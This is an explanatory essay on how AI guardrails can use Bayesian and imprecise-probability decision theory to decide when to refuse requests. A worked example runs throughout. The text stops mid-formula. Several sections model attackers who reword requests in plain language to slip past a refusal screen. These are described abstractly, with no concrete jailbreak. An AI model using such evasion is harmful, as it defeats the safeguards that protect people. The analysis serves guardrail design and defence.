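# Imprecise probabilities for safety decisions when adversaries choose the inputs

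## How a harm probability becomes a decision to refuse

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually screen requests. Some put a separate program, called a guardrail, in front of the main model, others train the model itself to decline certain requests, and many do both. The system has to answer or refuse without knowing who is asking. Nearly all requests are harmless, but a few come from people who want help with something dangerous, and some of those people word their requests to get past the screen.

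The standard tool for choices like this is Bayesian decision theory, in which one assigns a probability to harm and a loss to each kind of mistake, then chooses the act with the lower expected loss. Imprecise probability replaces the single probability with a set of them. Statisticians and philosophers developed it for situations where the evidence does not determine a single probability, and a screen that faces an opponent looks like such a situation. Judging whether it is requires understanding the single-probability case first.

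### Two acts and a hidden state

A request is either malicious or benign, but the system cannot observe which and must decide from the wording alone whether to answer or refuse. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes current guardrails in these terms. A language model judges each request and returns "block" or "pass", and its quality is measured by the share of malicious requests it passes and the share of benign requests it passes. The paper assumes that requests are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, which is false when an attacker reacts to the guardrail.

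The verdict is often based on a probability-like score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for one local language setting, uses the probability that the guard model assigns to the first token of its output. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and tuning for accuracy does not settle where it should be. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a threshold of 0.60 did best at labelling harmful prompts and 0.74 did best when the test scored the whole pipeline's decisions, but neither threshold reflects how serious a mistake would be.

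A loss table does. The one below serves for a small example that runs through everything that follows.

| | Request is malicious | Request is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 100 if suspiciously worded, 30 if plainly worded | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |

This section measures losses in units of one false refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request. Answering a malicious request causes a larger loss when the wording is plain, because disguise weakens the request. Similarly, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (2019) notes that a spammer who alters a message too much may lose whatever made it worth sending.

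Each entry is the loss relative to the better act in the same column, so the totals below are losses relative to a screener (whoever sets the policy) who could see which requests are malicious. With a single probability, this baseline does not affect which act has the lower expected loss, because adding a constant to both entries of a column raises the expected loss of both acts equally.

### The Bayes threshold

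Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, given its wording. Let L be the loss from answering a malicious request and c the loss from refusing a benign one. Answering then loses pL on average and refusing loses (1 − p)c. Refusal is the better act when

pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c / (c + L).

The right-hand side is the Bayes threshold. In the example, c is 1, so the threshold is 1/101 (just under 1%) for a suspiciously worded request and 1/31 (about 3.2%) for a plainly worded one.

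A screener should sometimes refuse a request that is very probably harmless. Elkan (2001) illustrates this with credit card transactions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In his example, refusing a fraudulent transaction gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 transaction if the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%, and a $100 transaction if it is above about 15.5%.

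AI developers reason in a similar way, mostly without the algebra. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, advises the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. It adds that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Under the threshold, refusing at one in 1,000 makes sense when the harm is at least 999 times as bad as a false refusal. The document also denies that an unhelpful response is "an automatically safe choice", which means that c is not zero.

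Real losses vary more than two numbers can represent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests on properties that include offensive risk, defensive benefit and how often legitimate users would ask for the same thing. Offensive risk and defensive benefit affect L and c. The frequency of legitimate requests affects p, because wording that is common among honest users is weak evidence of malice.

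An early form of this threshold comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, set out to minimise the expected risk of reading smudged characters, and let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), relates the error rate to the rejection rate under the best such rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the two-class case, in which a wrong label has a loss of 1, a rejection has a smaller loss r, and the machine rejects whenever the probability of the positive class lies between r and 1 − r. Statisticians call this rejection or abstention; for an AI system it is refusal. Chow's machine could choose either label or reject, but a screen refuses both unclear and plainly harmful requests,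 so it needs only the lower of his two cut-offs.

### The running example

One request in 1,000 is malicious, so the prior, the probability of harm before the system has seen the request, is 0.1%. Each request's wording is either "suspicious" or "plain". Wording is suspicious in 2% of benign requests and has historically been suspicious in 80% of malicious ones. The posterior is the probability of harm after the system has seen the wording.

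Counting a million requests makes the calculation easy. A thousand are malicious, of which 800 are suspiciously worded. Of the 999,000 benign requests, 19,980 are. So 20,780 requests look suspicious, and 800 of them are malicious:

P(malicious | suspicious) = 800 / 20,780 ≈ 3.85%.

That is well above the 1% threshold for suspicious wording. For plain wording, the posterior is 200 / 979,220, or about 0.02%, far below the 3.2% threshold. The Bayes policy is therefore to refuse suspicious requests and answer plain ones, even though about 25 of every 26 people refused meant no harm.

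Its expected loss per request is about 0.026. False refusals contribute 0.999 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.020, and malicious requests that get through in plain wording contribute 0.001 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.006.

If every attacker switches to plain wording, false refusals still contribute 0.020 to the loss. The malicious requests are all answered and contribute 0.001 × 30 = 0.030. The total loss almost doubles, to about 0.050.

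| Policy | Attackers word requests as before | All attackers use plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.086 | 0.030 |
| Refuse suspicious, answer plain | 0.026 | 0.050 |
| Refuse everything | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Every refused request is now benign, so the refusals prevent no harm. A screener relying on the old data would still put the probability that a refused request is harmful at 3.85%, when it is now zero. Answering everything would reduce the loss to 0.030, but only until the attackers noticed and went back to suspicious wording, which would raise it to 0.100.

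*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review, traces this chase in machine learning to 2004 work by Dalvi and colleagues. In that work, the defender first assumes clean data and computes the best classifier, the attacker responds to that classifier, the defender responds to the attack, and so on. Game theory can be used to find the equilibrium at which the chase in the example ends.

### What the screener does not know

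The example supplied every number. A real screener is unsure of several, and they do not all matter equally.

Suppose the share of attackers is not one in 1,000 but the wording habits of each group are as stated. Elkan proved a formula for this case, in which only the base rate changes. In terms of odds, the posterior changes by the same factor as the prior. If the share of attackers rose to one in 100, the posterior after suspicious wording would rise from 3.85% to about 29%, but the policy would not change. The Bayes policy is the same for any share of attackers between about one in 4,000 and 14%. The screener can therefore overestimate the share by a factor of four, or underestimate it by a factor of 140, and still refuse the right requests, though the size of the loss will differ.

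Not knowing how requests will be worded does more damage. Elkan's formula assumes that each group's wording stays fixed, but here the wording changes. If the other numbers stay the same, refusing suspicious requests is the best policy as long as at least 20% of malicious requests look suspicious. Below 20%, the screener does better to answer everything. Measurements of a real guardrail in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* show a similar sensitivity. As the threshold became more permissive, the share of harmful prompts answered stayed low on one test set, AdvBench, but rose substantially on another, XSTest's unsafe prompts. The protection a threshold gives depends on which malicious requests arrive, and this would not have been visible in a test on AdvBench alone.

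How attackers will respond to the policy is also uncertain. The historical 80% describes people who faced some earlier screen, or none, so even a perfect record of their wording would not show what they will do under a new policy. *Adversarial classification* (2018) models beliefs about the adversary's response separately. Its classifier uses data assumed to be clean to estimate the share of each class and the features each class has in the adversary's absence. It also needs a further set of beliefs about how the adversary will alter what he sends.

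An adaptive attacker chooses inputs in response to the policy in force, while an oblivious attacker fixes them beforehand. The distinction comes from the study of online algorithms, which must act on each input as it arrives. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a computer cache that holds one of two pages. An adversary requests pages one at a time, and after each miss the machine picks at random which page to keep. An adversary who sees the random picks can force a miss in every round, but one who fixes all n requests in advance does so with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

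The oblivious adversary in that literature may study the algorithm before writing the list, but cannot see its random draws. Such an adversary is therefore as dangerous as an adaptive one against a screen that uses no randomness. For the policy in the example, it matters most whether attackers chose their wording before or after they learned how the screen works.

None of this shows yet that a single probability is the wrong tool. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) divide an analyst's uncertainty about an opponent in a comparable way. Their last component, "concept uncertainty", is ignorance of how the opponent makes decisions. Their approach is still Bayesian. The analyst puts subjective probabilities on the opponent's aims, beliefs and style of reasoning, uses them to work out a distribution over the opponent's actions, and maximises expected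 utility against it. They also complain that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes an opponent who always does the most damaging thing. The same complaint might apply to a screener who planned for the worst wording on every request.

### Replacing the number with a set

The alternative is to write down every distribution that the evidence leaves open. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents what someone believes. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that some writers drop both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one probability distribution and the committee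 as a whole represents the belief.

Given a credal set M and a quantity f, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the lower and upper expectation as the smallest and largest expected values that members of the set assign to f:

lower expectation of f = min of E_P[f] over all P in M,
upper expectation of f = max of E_P[f] over all P in M.

In the example, suppose the screener trusts every number except the share of malicious requests that look suspicious. Call it q, and suppose all the screener will say is that q lies somewhere between 0 and 80%. Each value of q gives one distribution over the four combinations of malicious or benign and suspicious or plain, and together these distributions form a credal set. Under the policy of refusing suspicious requests, the expected loss is

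0.020 + 0.030 × (1 − q).

This is a straight line in q, so its extremes fall at the ends of the range. The lower expectation of the loss is 0.026, at q = 80%, and the upper expectation is 0.050, at q = 0. A Bayesian who thought the two ends equally likely would report 0.038, which is usable but doesn't show how much the expected loss could change if attackers behaved differently.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, face the same choice in designing a guardrail that rejects an AI system's proposed actions when the risk of harm is too high. They too imagine a committee, whose members hold rival theories of the world, one of them correct. Averaging the members' harm probabilities works if the correct member is in the majority, but can fail badly otherwise. Taking the highest probability gives an upper bound on the risk whichever member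 is correct, but rejects more actions. Their own proposal lies between the two, and discounts a theory that predicts harm when the data make that theory implausible. It still requires the true theory to be among those considered.

A screener with an interval of harm probabilities still needs a rule for deciding whether to refuse, and the several available rules can disagree. The first question is whether a screener can coherently hold a single prior when an opponent chooses the inputs and may know the policy. The second is whether working from a credal set instead would reduce losses to attackers by more than it adds in false refusals on clean traffic, the requests of people who are not trying to defeat the screen.

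## What coherence arguments say about an opponent who chooses the inputs

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probabilities as coherent if no opponent could combine bets, at the odds those probabilities imply, so that the person loses whatever happens. He showed that probabilities are coherent exactly when they obey the ordinary laws of probability. His argument already includes an opponent who chooses the bets, so it bears directly on whether a screener may hold a single prior against an attacker.

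### De Finetti's betting argument

Suppose the screener has to set a single price at which it will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1,000 if the next request is malicious and nothing otherwise. In Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, someone who prices an uncertain quantity X at μ must accept any bet of the form c(X − μ), where the opponent picks the constant c. The person buys if c is positive and sells if it is negative, and the size of c sets the number of tickets. The person's degree of belief that the request is malicious is the price divided by the payout, so a price of 1 means a probability of one in 1,000.

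To avoid a sure loss, prices must meet three conditions. They cannot be negative, because the opponent would collect money for taking a ticket that can never lose money. A ticket on something certain must cost its full payout, or the opponent gains the difference. And the prices of tickets on two mutually exclusive events must add up to the price of a ticket that pays if either event happens.

In the running example, an opponent can make a sure profit if the screener's prices don't add up. Of every 10,000 requests, eight are malicious and suspiciously worded and two are malicious and plainly worded, so tickets that pay 1,000 on those two events should cost 0.80 and 0.20. Suppose the screener posts these prices but asks 0.90 for a ticket on "malicious". The opponent sells the screener the first two tickets for 1.00 and buys the third for 0.90. If the next request is malicious, the screener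 collects 1,000 on one ticket and pays 1,000 on another. If it is benign, no ticket pays. Either way, the screener loses 0.10. If the third price were above 1.00, the opponent would profit by reversing every trade.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955: if prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each bet has an expected value of zero at those prices, so any finite set of them does too, but a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

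An opponent who picks every bet but knows only the prices cannot force a loss on someone whose prices are coherent, even if he is hostile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incoherence, which is an internal fault, from losing to a bookmaker who knows more facts, which can happen to anyone. The existence of an adversary therefore does not make a single prior incoherent. De Finetti's theorem is closely related to game theory. *On a Theorem of De Finetti, Oddsmaking, and Game Theory* (Heath and Sudderth, 1972) proves a generalisation of it that implies a general form of von Neumann's theorem on the value of a game.

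A screener who answers a suspiciously worded request is in effect making a bet. Compared with refusing, answering gains 1 if the request is benign and loses 100 if it is malicious. Selling a ticket for 1 that pays the buyer 101 if the request is malicious has the same payoffs, and the Bayes threshold of 1/101 is the ticket's price divided by its payout.

Critics of the betting argument often point out that a person with incoherent prices can decline to bet. A screener does not have that option, because leaving a request unanswered is a refusal. Critics also object that the argument assumes bets that are acceptable singly are acceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both. This objection does apply to screeners, since two answers may do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms.

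### Betting against someone who knows more

A screener who buys and sells at the same price loses money to a better-informed bettor. Suppose the screener's posterior that a suspiciously worded request is malicious is 3.85%, so it prices a ticket that pays 100 if the request is malicious at 3.85. A bettor who knows the truth buys the ticket when the request is malicious and sells it when the request is benign. The screener loses 96.15 in the first case and 3.85 in the second, or about 7.40 on average. No other single price would avoid a loss, because the average loss at price x is about 3.85 + 0.92x, which is still 3.85 when x is zero. The screener is nevertheless coherent, even though it loses every time, because the bettor could not have chosen these bets from the prices alone, without knowing whether the request was malicious.

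De Finetti knew of the difficulty. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris 1997) quotes him as saying that better-informed bettors "would bring us to game theoretic considerations".

Separate prices for buying and selling solve the problem when only some bettors are informed. Suppose one bettor in ten knows the truth and the rest buy or sell at random. An offer to buy is slight evidence of malice, and Bayes' theorem raises the probability from 3.85% to 4.67%. An offer to sell lowers it to 3.17%. A screener who sells at 4.67 and buys at 3.17 breaks even on average. If half the bettors were informed, the screener would have to sell at 10.72 and buy at 1.32 to break even. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, treats the gap between the two prices, the bid-ask spread, as a measure of how adversarial a situation is. But all four prices are conditional probabilities derived from a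 single prior, so a spread does not show that the person quoting it has a credal set.

In Morris's model, both people have private information, and a bet goes ahead only if both accept it. Each must therefore allow for what the other's acceptance reveals. If their signals vary continuously and smoothly enough, each person bets on the event at low prices, bets against it at high prices and declines in between. With a finite number of possible signals, this pattern can fail. In one example, a person with a prior of 5/6 and an unfavourable signal bets on the event at prices from 2/3 to 5/7, declines at the better prices between 5/9 and 2/3, and accepts again at 5/9 and below. Once the price drops below 2/3, opponents with favourable signals withdraw, so anyone still willing to take the other side has an unfavourable signal.

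Morris argues that much apparent aversion to unknown probabilities is really caution about better-informed counterparties, and that people may apply this caution out of habit even where nobody can exploit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) similarly interpret the preference for known odds that Ellsberg made famous.

The statistician Peter Walley, following earlier work by C.A.B. Smith and Peter Williams, built his theory of imprecise probability on a person's buying and selling prices. The lower expectation is the highest price at which the person commits to buy, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which the person commits to sell. In Wheeler's example, someone will buy a one-euro ticket for up to 30 cents and sell it for at least 70, and has no obligation at prices in between. Coherence still forbids sure losses but no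 longer requires a single probability.

De Finetti and Leonard Savage objected in 1962 that using an interval instead of a single probability costs money. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, retell their example in euros. A seller offers 100 tickets on an event and 100 against it. Each set has one ticket at every whole-euro price from 1 to 100, and each winning ticket pays 100 euros. Someone with a probability of 63% buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. De Finetti and Savage argued that someone with an interval from 53% to 73% buys only 53 and 27, and so ends up with 90 euros less than the first buyer whether or not the event happens.

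Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this person can compare whole bundles of tickets instead of judging each ticket separately. Someone who does this would reject any bundle that another beats in every case, and could buy the same tickets as the person with the single probability. The reply succeeds, but it shows that someone with two prices still needs a decision rule.

Screening also differs from Walley's scheme in that his bettor can stay out without loss, while the screener can stay out only by refusing, which incurs a loss of 1 whenever the request is benign.

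The informed bettor's importance for a screen depends on what the screener knows about attackers' habits. An attacker always knows more about his own request than the screener does. The posterior of 3.85% already accounts for this, because it reflects how often malicious and benign users send suspicious wording. The posterior becomes wrong when those habits change, and the refusal policy can change them.

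### When the policy changes the requests

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probabilities from preferences among acts of any kind, including bets. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution over the states, which is the same for every act. A screener who treats the attackers' wording as the state breaks this assumption.

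In the running example, attackers moved to plain wording because of the refusals and would drop it if the refusals stopped. Answering everything would be the better policy if their wording stayed the same, which is why it looks better once they have moved.

Richard Jeffrey's later decision theory handles this by using the probability of each state given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes that Jeffrey, unlike Savage, did not keep beliefs and values neatly separable. One can also stay within Savage's framework by redefining each state as a description of what attackers would do under every policy, for example "plain wording if the screener refuses suspicious requests, suspicious wording otherwise". The policy does not affect which of these descriptions is true, so a single prior over them is legitimate again.

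This repair means the prior must cover many more possibilities. With two kinds of wording, there are four possible descriptions for two policies and 1,024 for ten. The data also cover only how attackers respond to policies that the screener has tried.

### A prior over the attacker's responses

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed in 1982 that a player in a game should form a subjective distribution over the opponent's choices and maximise expected utility against it. They rejected relying on solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Harsanyi objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), that this ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought equilibrium reasoning could help a player form expectations even about less rational opponents.

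Kadane and Larkey did not explain how to construct the distribution. Adversarial risk analysis, the Bayesian approach of Banks and colleagues, supplies a method. For an attacker who sees the defence before acting, the defender chooses the policy d that maximises

ψ(d) = Σ ψ(d, a) p(a | d), summed over the possible attacks a.

Here ψ(d, a) is the defender's expected utility from using policy d against attack a, and p(a | d) is the defender's probability that the attacker responds to d with a. Because that probability depends on d, the formula accounts for the policy's effect on the requests.

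The defender estimates p(a | d) by modelling the attacker's decision, usually assuming that he picks the attack with the highest expected utility for him. The defender does not know the attacker's utilities or his beliefs about what will succeed, and so puts probability distributions on both. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) gives a simulation method for the case where the attacker cannot see the defender's choice. The defender draws one set of utilities and beliefs for the attacker, including his beliefs about the defence, and computes his best attack. After many such draws, the defender estimates each attack's probability as the share of draws in which it was the best. When the attacker can see the policy, the defender repeats the simulation for each policy and does not need to model the attacker's beliefs about it.

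In the running example, suppose attackers value an answer at the loss it causes, which is 100 for a suspicious request and 30 for a plain one, and that rewording a suspicious request plainly reduces the attacker's gain by k. If the screener refuses suspicious requests, the attacker gains 30 − k from plain wording and nothing from suspicious wording, so he rewords whenever k is below 30. If the screener answers everything, the attacker gains 100 from suspicious wording and has no reason to reword. A screener who is 90% sure that k is below 30 still refuses suspicious requests, because she expects to lose 0.047 per request by refusing them and 0.100 by answering everything.

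The exact figure of 90% hardly matters here, because refusing suspicious requests loses between 0.020 and 0.050 whatever share of attackers reword their requests. That is at most half of what answering everything loses. It matters more to have separate beliefs about the response to each policy. In other cases, the exact figure will matter more. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, lists several reasons why beliefs about a game's outcome may be imprecise, including incomplete knowledge of the payoffs and multiple equilibria.

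Banks and colleagues also show that, when the attacker sees the defence first, their solution coincides with Harsanyi's equilibrium for games with incomplete information. Each possible combination of the attacker's utilities and beliefs corresponds to one of Harsanyi's "types". Harsanyi assumed that the players share a prior over types and all know it. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's prior, which is more realistic when attackers hide their aims. It can also accommodate much of Harsanyi's objection, because a defender who suspects that the attacker reasons his way to an equilibrium can assign that a probability of, say, one-third.

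### Opponents who model the screener

An attacker who cannot see the policy has to guess it, and the screener then has to guess what the attacker believes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* distinguishes attackers who observe the whole defence, attackers who observe none of it and attackers who lack only some private information. The screener can avoid modelling the attacker's beliefs about the defence only if the attacker observes all of it.

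Suppose rewording is free, so k is zero. An attacker who thinks the screener refuses suspicious requests with probability b expects 100(1 − b) from suspicious wording and 30 from plain wording. He chooses plain wording if b is above 70%, so the screener needs a distribution for b. But a thoughtful attacker will work out b from what he thinks the screener expects of him, so the screener needs a view about that too, and so on without end.

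In adversarial risk analysis, the defender stops the regress when there is no information left to support another level, and puts a non-informative distribution there. Banks and colleagues relate this to "level-k" thinking, in which a level-0 player does not reason strategically and each higher-level player responds to an opponent one level below. They cite studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

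The stopping point can determine the policy. Suppose the screener stops at b and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Then 70% of attackers use suspicious wording, and refusing suspicious requests is best. An attacker who foresees this uses plain wording, which makes it best to answer everything. An attacker who foresees that goes back to suspicious wording, so refusing suspicious requests is best again, and the recommendation keeps changing with every level.

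A screener can spread the prior over several levels. Equal weights on these three attackers imply that 57% of malicious requests will be suspicious, which favours refusal. But the weights are hard to justify, and how people behave in experimental games is weak evidence about attackers who have time to study a system.

Past attacks might supply the probability that introspection cannot. The simplest method that Banks and colleagues describe adds the number of past attacks of each kind to a number of imaginary ones that represent the prior. Suppose the screener starts with eight imaginary suspicious attacks and two plain ones, then identifies 31 plain ones in a row. The estimated share of suspicious attacks falls from 80% to 8/41, or 19.5%, just below the 20% needed to justify refusals, so the screener stops refusing. The attackers will respond to that change, and the method doesn't account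 for their response.

A richer prior could include strategies that respond to earlier actions. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such a prior can succeed. Their players repeat a game indefinitely, observe each other's actions and maximise expected discounted payoff. Each has a prior over the others' strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan for responding to any history. If each prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use, the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run, and their behaviour comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A prior meets this condition if it gives some probability, however small, to the opponents' true strategies.

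The theorem guarantees less for a screener than it seems to, because it concerns forecasts of what will actually happen. A screener who always refuses suspicious requests may learn exactly how attackers behave under that policy but nothing about how they would behave under another. In practice, the screener may also never find out which of the answered requests were malicious.

John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that the condition on priors is hard to satisfy. Suppose each player's prior lets them learn to predict any opponent whose strategy comes from some set, and the sets are similar for both players and rich enough to include simple variations on their members. Nachbar proved that, in a large class of repeated games, the players' best strategies then cannot all belong to these sets. Players who optimise therefore end up acting in ways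 that their opponents' priors did not prepare them to predict.

A simplified version of the reasoning applies to the running example. Each week the screener updates a prior and either refuses suspicious requests or answers everything, whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose an attacker knows the prior and can repeat the calculation. He uses plain wording in the weeks when the screener will refuse suspicious requests and suspicious wording in the others. If the screener could learn to predict him by updating this prior, it would eventually choose the right policy for his next move. But he always makes the move for which its policy is wrong, so it cannot learn to predict him from this prior, however much data arrives. Adding this attacker to the prior would change the screener's choices, and a new attacker could exploit those instead.

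### What a coherent screener can still lose

Coherence rules out some bad policies. Banks and colleagues state that if the defender's prior gives every attack positive probability, the policy with the highest expected utility is undominated, which means no other policy does at least as well against every attack and better against some. In the example, refusing everything loses 0.999 per request whatever the attackers do, while answering everything loses at most 0.100, so no prior over the attackers' wording could justify refusing everything.

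Coherence puts no limit on losses to an attacker with low prior probability. A screener who is certain that attackers use plain wording under every policy is coherent, and answers everything. If attackers use suspicious wording instead, the screener loses 0.100 per request, but would have lost only 0.020 by refusing suspicious requests. The screener can use Bayes' theorem to correct a mistaken belief only if the prior gave the truth some probability and the screener finds out which requests were malicious.

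A screener with a credal set can also be coherent in Walley's sense, so the betting arguments do not show whether to use one prior or many. That choice has to be based on the resulting policies' losses under attack and on clean traffic.

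## Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

To compare the rules for choosing with a credal set, suppose the screener knows only that the share of malicious requests is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, not that it is one in 1,000. The historical wording rates still hold.

When a request is worded suspiciously, the posterior probability that it comes from an attacker lies between 0.40% and 28.8%. The expected loss of answering is 0.40 if attackers are rare and 28.8 if they are common, while the expected loss of refusing falls from 0.996 to 0.71. Answering is better if attackers are rare enough, and otherwise refusing is better.

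### Four rules

Write M for the credal set and E_P[loss(a)] for the expected loss of act a under a distribution P in M. The Gamma-minimax rule selects the act whose worst expected loss is smallest:

choose a to minimise max over P in M of E_P[loss(a)].

Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, trace the rule to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1951. Writers who count gains instead of losses call it Gamma-maximin. In the example, the worst figure is 28.8 for answering and 0.996 for refusing, so the screener refuses.

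Minimax regret compares each act with the best act under the same distribution, and selects the act that can fall short by the least:

choose a to minimise max over P in M of (E_P[loss(a)] − min over b of E_P[loss(b)]).

If one request in 100 is malicious, answering loses 28.1 more than refusing. If one in 10,000 is malicious, refusing loses 0.60 more than answering. Answering has the larger maximum regret, so the screener again refuses.

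E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, permits every act that is best under at least one distribution in the set:

a is permitted if some P in M gives E_P[loss(a)] ≤ E_P[loss(b)] for every act b.

Answering is best when the share of attackers is below about one in 4,000, and refusing is best above that. The range includes shares on both sides of this threshold, so the rule permits either answering or refusing.

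Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an act only if some single rival has a lower expected loss under every distribution:

a is permitted if, for every act b, some P in M gives E_P[loss(a)] ≤ E_P[loss(b)].

The last two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers. E-admissibility needs one distribution that favours a over all its rivals, while maximality allows a different distribution for each rival. With only two acts, each has a single rival, so the two rules coincide, as Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. Maximality therefore permits both acts too.

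| Rule | Answer | Refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-minimax | worst expected loss 28.8 | worst expected loss 0.996 | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | worst regret 28.1 | worst regret 0.60 | Refuse |
| E-admissibility | best if share is below 1 in 4,000 | best if share is above 1 in 4,000 | Either |
| Maximality | refusing is not always better | answering is not always better | Either |

When a request is plainly worded, all four rules lead to answering, because answering loses at most 0.06 and refusing loses at least 0.998. Troffaes assumes that the choice of act does not affect the probabilities. The example satisfies this assumption only because it holds the number of attackers and their wording fixed.

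Gamma-minimax and minimax regret can lead to different choices. If the upper limit on the share were one in 3,300 instead of one in 100, the posterior would be at most 1.2%. Answering would then lose at most 1.20 and refusing at most 0.996, so refusing would still be the Gamma-minimax choice. But the regret would be at most 0.21 for answering and 0.60 for refusing, so answering would be the minimax regret choice. With two acts, minimax regret is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the posterior interval with the Bayes threshold, while Gamma-minimax is roughly equivalent to comparing the top of the interval with that threshold.

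Gamma-minimax also depends on the baseline from which the screener measures losses. Adding the same constant to the losses from answering and refusing one type of request can change the choice under a set of probabilities, but not under a single probability. If every benign request carried a further loss of 200 whatever the screener did, the maximum expected loss would be 199.6 for answering and 200.2 for refusing, so Gamma-minimax would favour answering. Such a large fixed loss is unrealistic for a screen, but this dependence is a reason to state the baseline. The other three rules compare acts under one distribution at a time, so the constant cancels out.

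### When a rule permits both acts

A deployed system has to choose one act, but E-admissibility and maximality can permit several, so they need a tie-break. Troffaes proves that a Gamma-minimax act is always maximal, which makes Gamma-minimax a natural choice. Levi's own theory adds conditions to E-admissibility that depend on the decision-maker's values.

For a screen with two acts, maximality with this tie-break always gives the same result as Gamma-minimax alone. Maximality is still useful because it identifies the requests that the evidence does not settle. The system could send those to a human reviewer or ask the user for more detail. The developer should choose the tie-break rule in advance. If the system broke ties arbitrarily, identical requests would get different treatment, and a persistent attacker would eventually get an answer.

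Asking for more detail is a third act, and with three acts a Gamma-minimax tie-break can choose one that is not E-admissible. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The first option pays 2.35 for certain, the second pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and the third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The first has the highest guaranteed expected value, so it is the Gamma-minimax choice, and it is also maximal. It is not E-admissible, because at every probability in the range one of the other options has a higher expected value. Someone who picked the second option with probability 20% and the third with probability 80% would expect 2.40 whether the coin landed heads or tails, more than the certain 2.35. Applying Gamma-minimax only among the E-admissible acts avoids this mistake.

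### The case for sets

The best-known argument that a single probability is too restrictive comes from the choices Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue".

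No single probability distribution fits both a preference for betting on red over blue and a preference for betting on "not red" over "not blue". The first implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Gamma-minimax, which here picks the bet with the highest guaranteed chance of winning, yields both preferences if the credal set fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets that of blue range from 0 to 2/3. The guaranteed chance is then 1/3 on red and 0 on blue, and 2/3 on "not red" and 1/3 on "not blue".

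This pattern is weak support for using sets of probabilities in a screen. In some experiments, people showed it less often than its fame suggests, and they might also show it because they are wary of dealing with someone who knows more than they do. Even if everyone had this preference, that would not establish that a screener should choose the same way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, argue from axioms about preferences among acts whose outcomes may include lotteries with known odds. Three of the axioms are standard: preferences are complete and transitive, they are continuous, and an act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall.

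Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the standard independence axiom, which says that if f is better than g, mixing each with any third act h, in the same proportions, leaves the preference unchanged. They require this only when h has the same outcome in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion, which says that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy these five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that f is at least as good as g whenever

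min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)],

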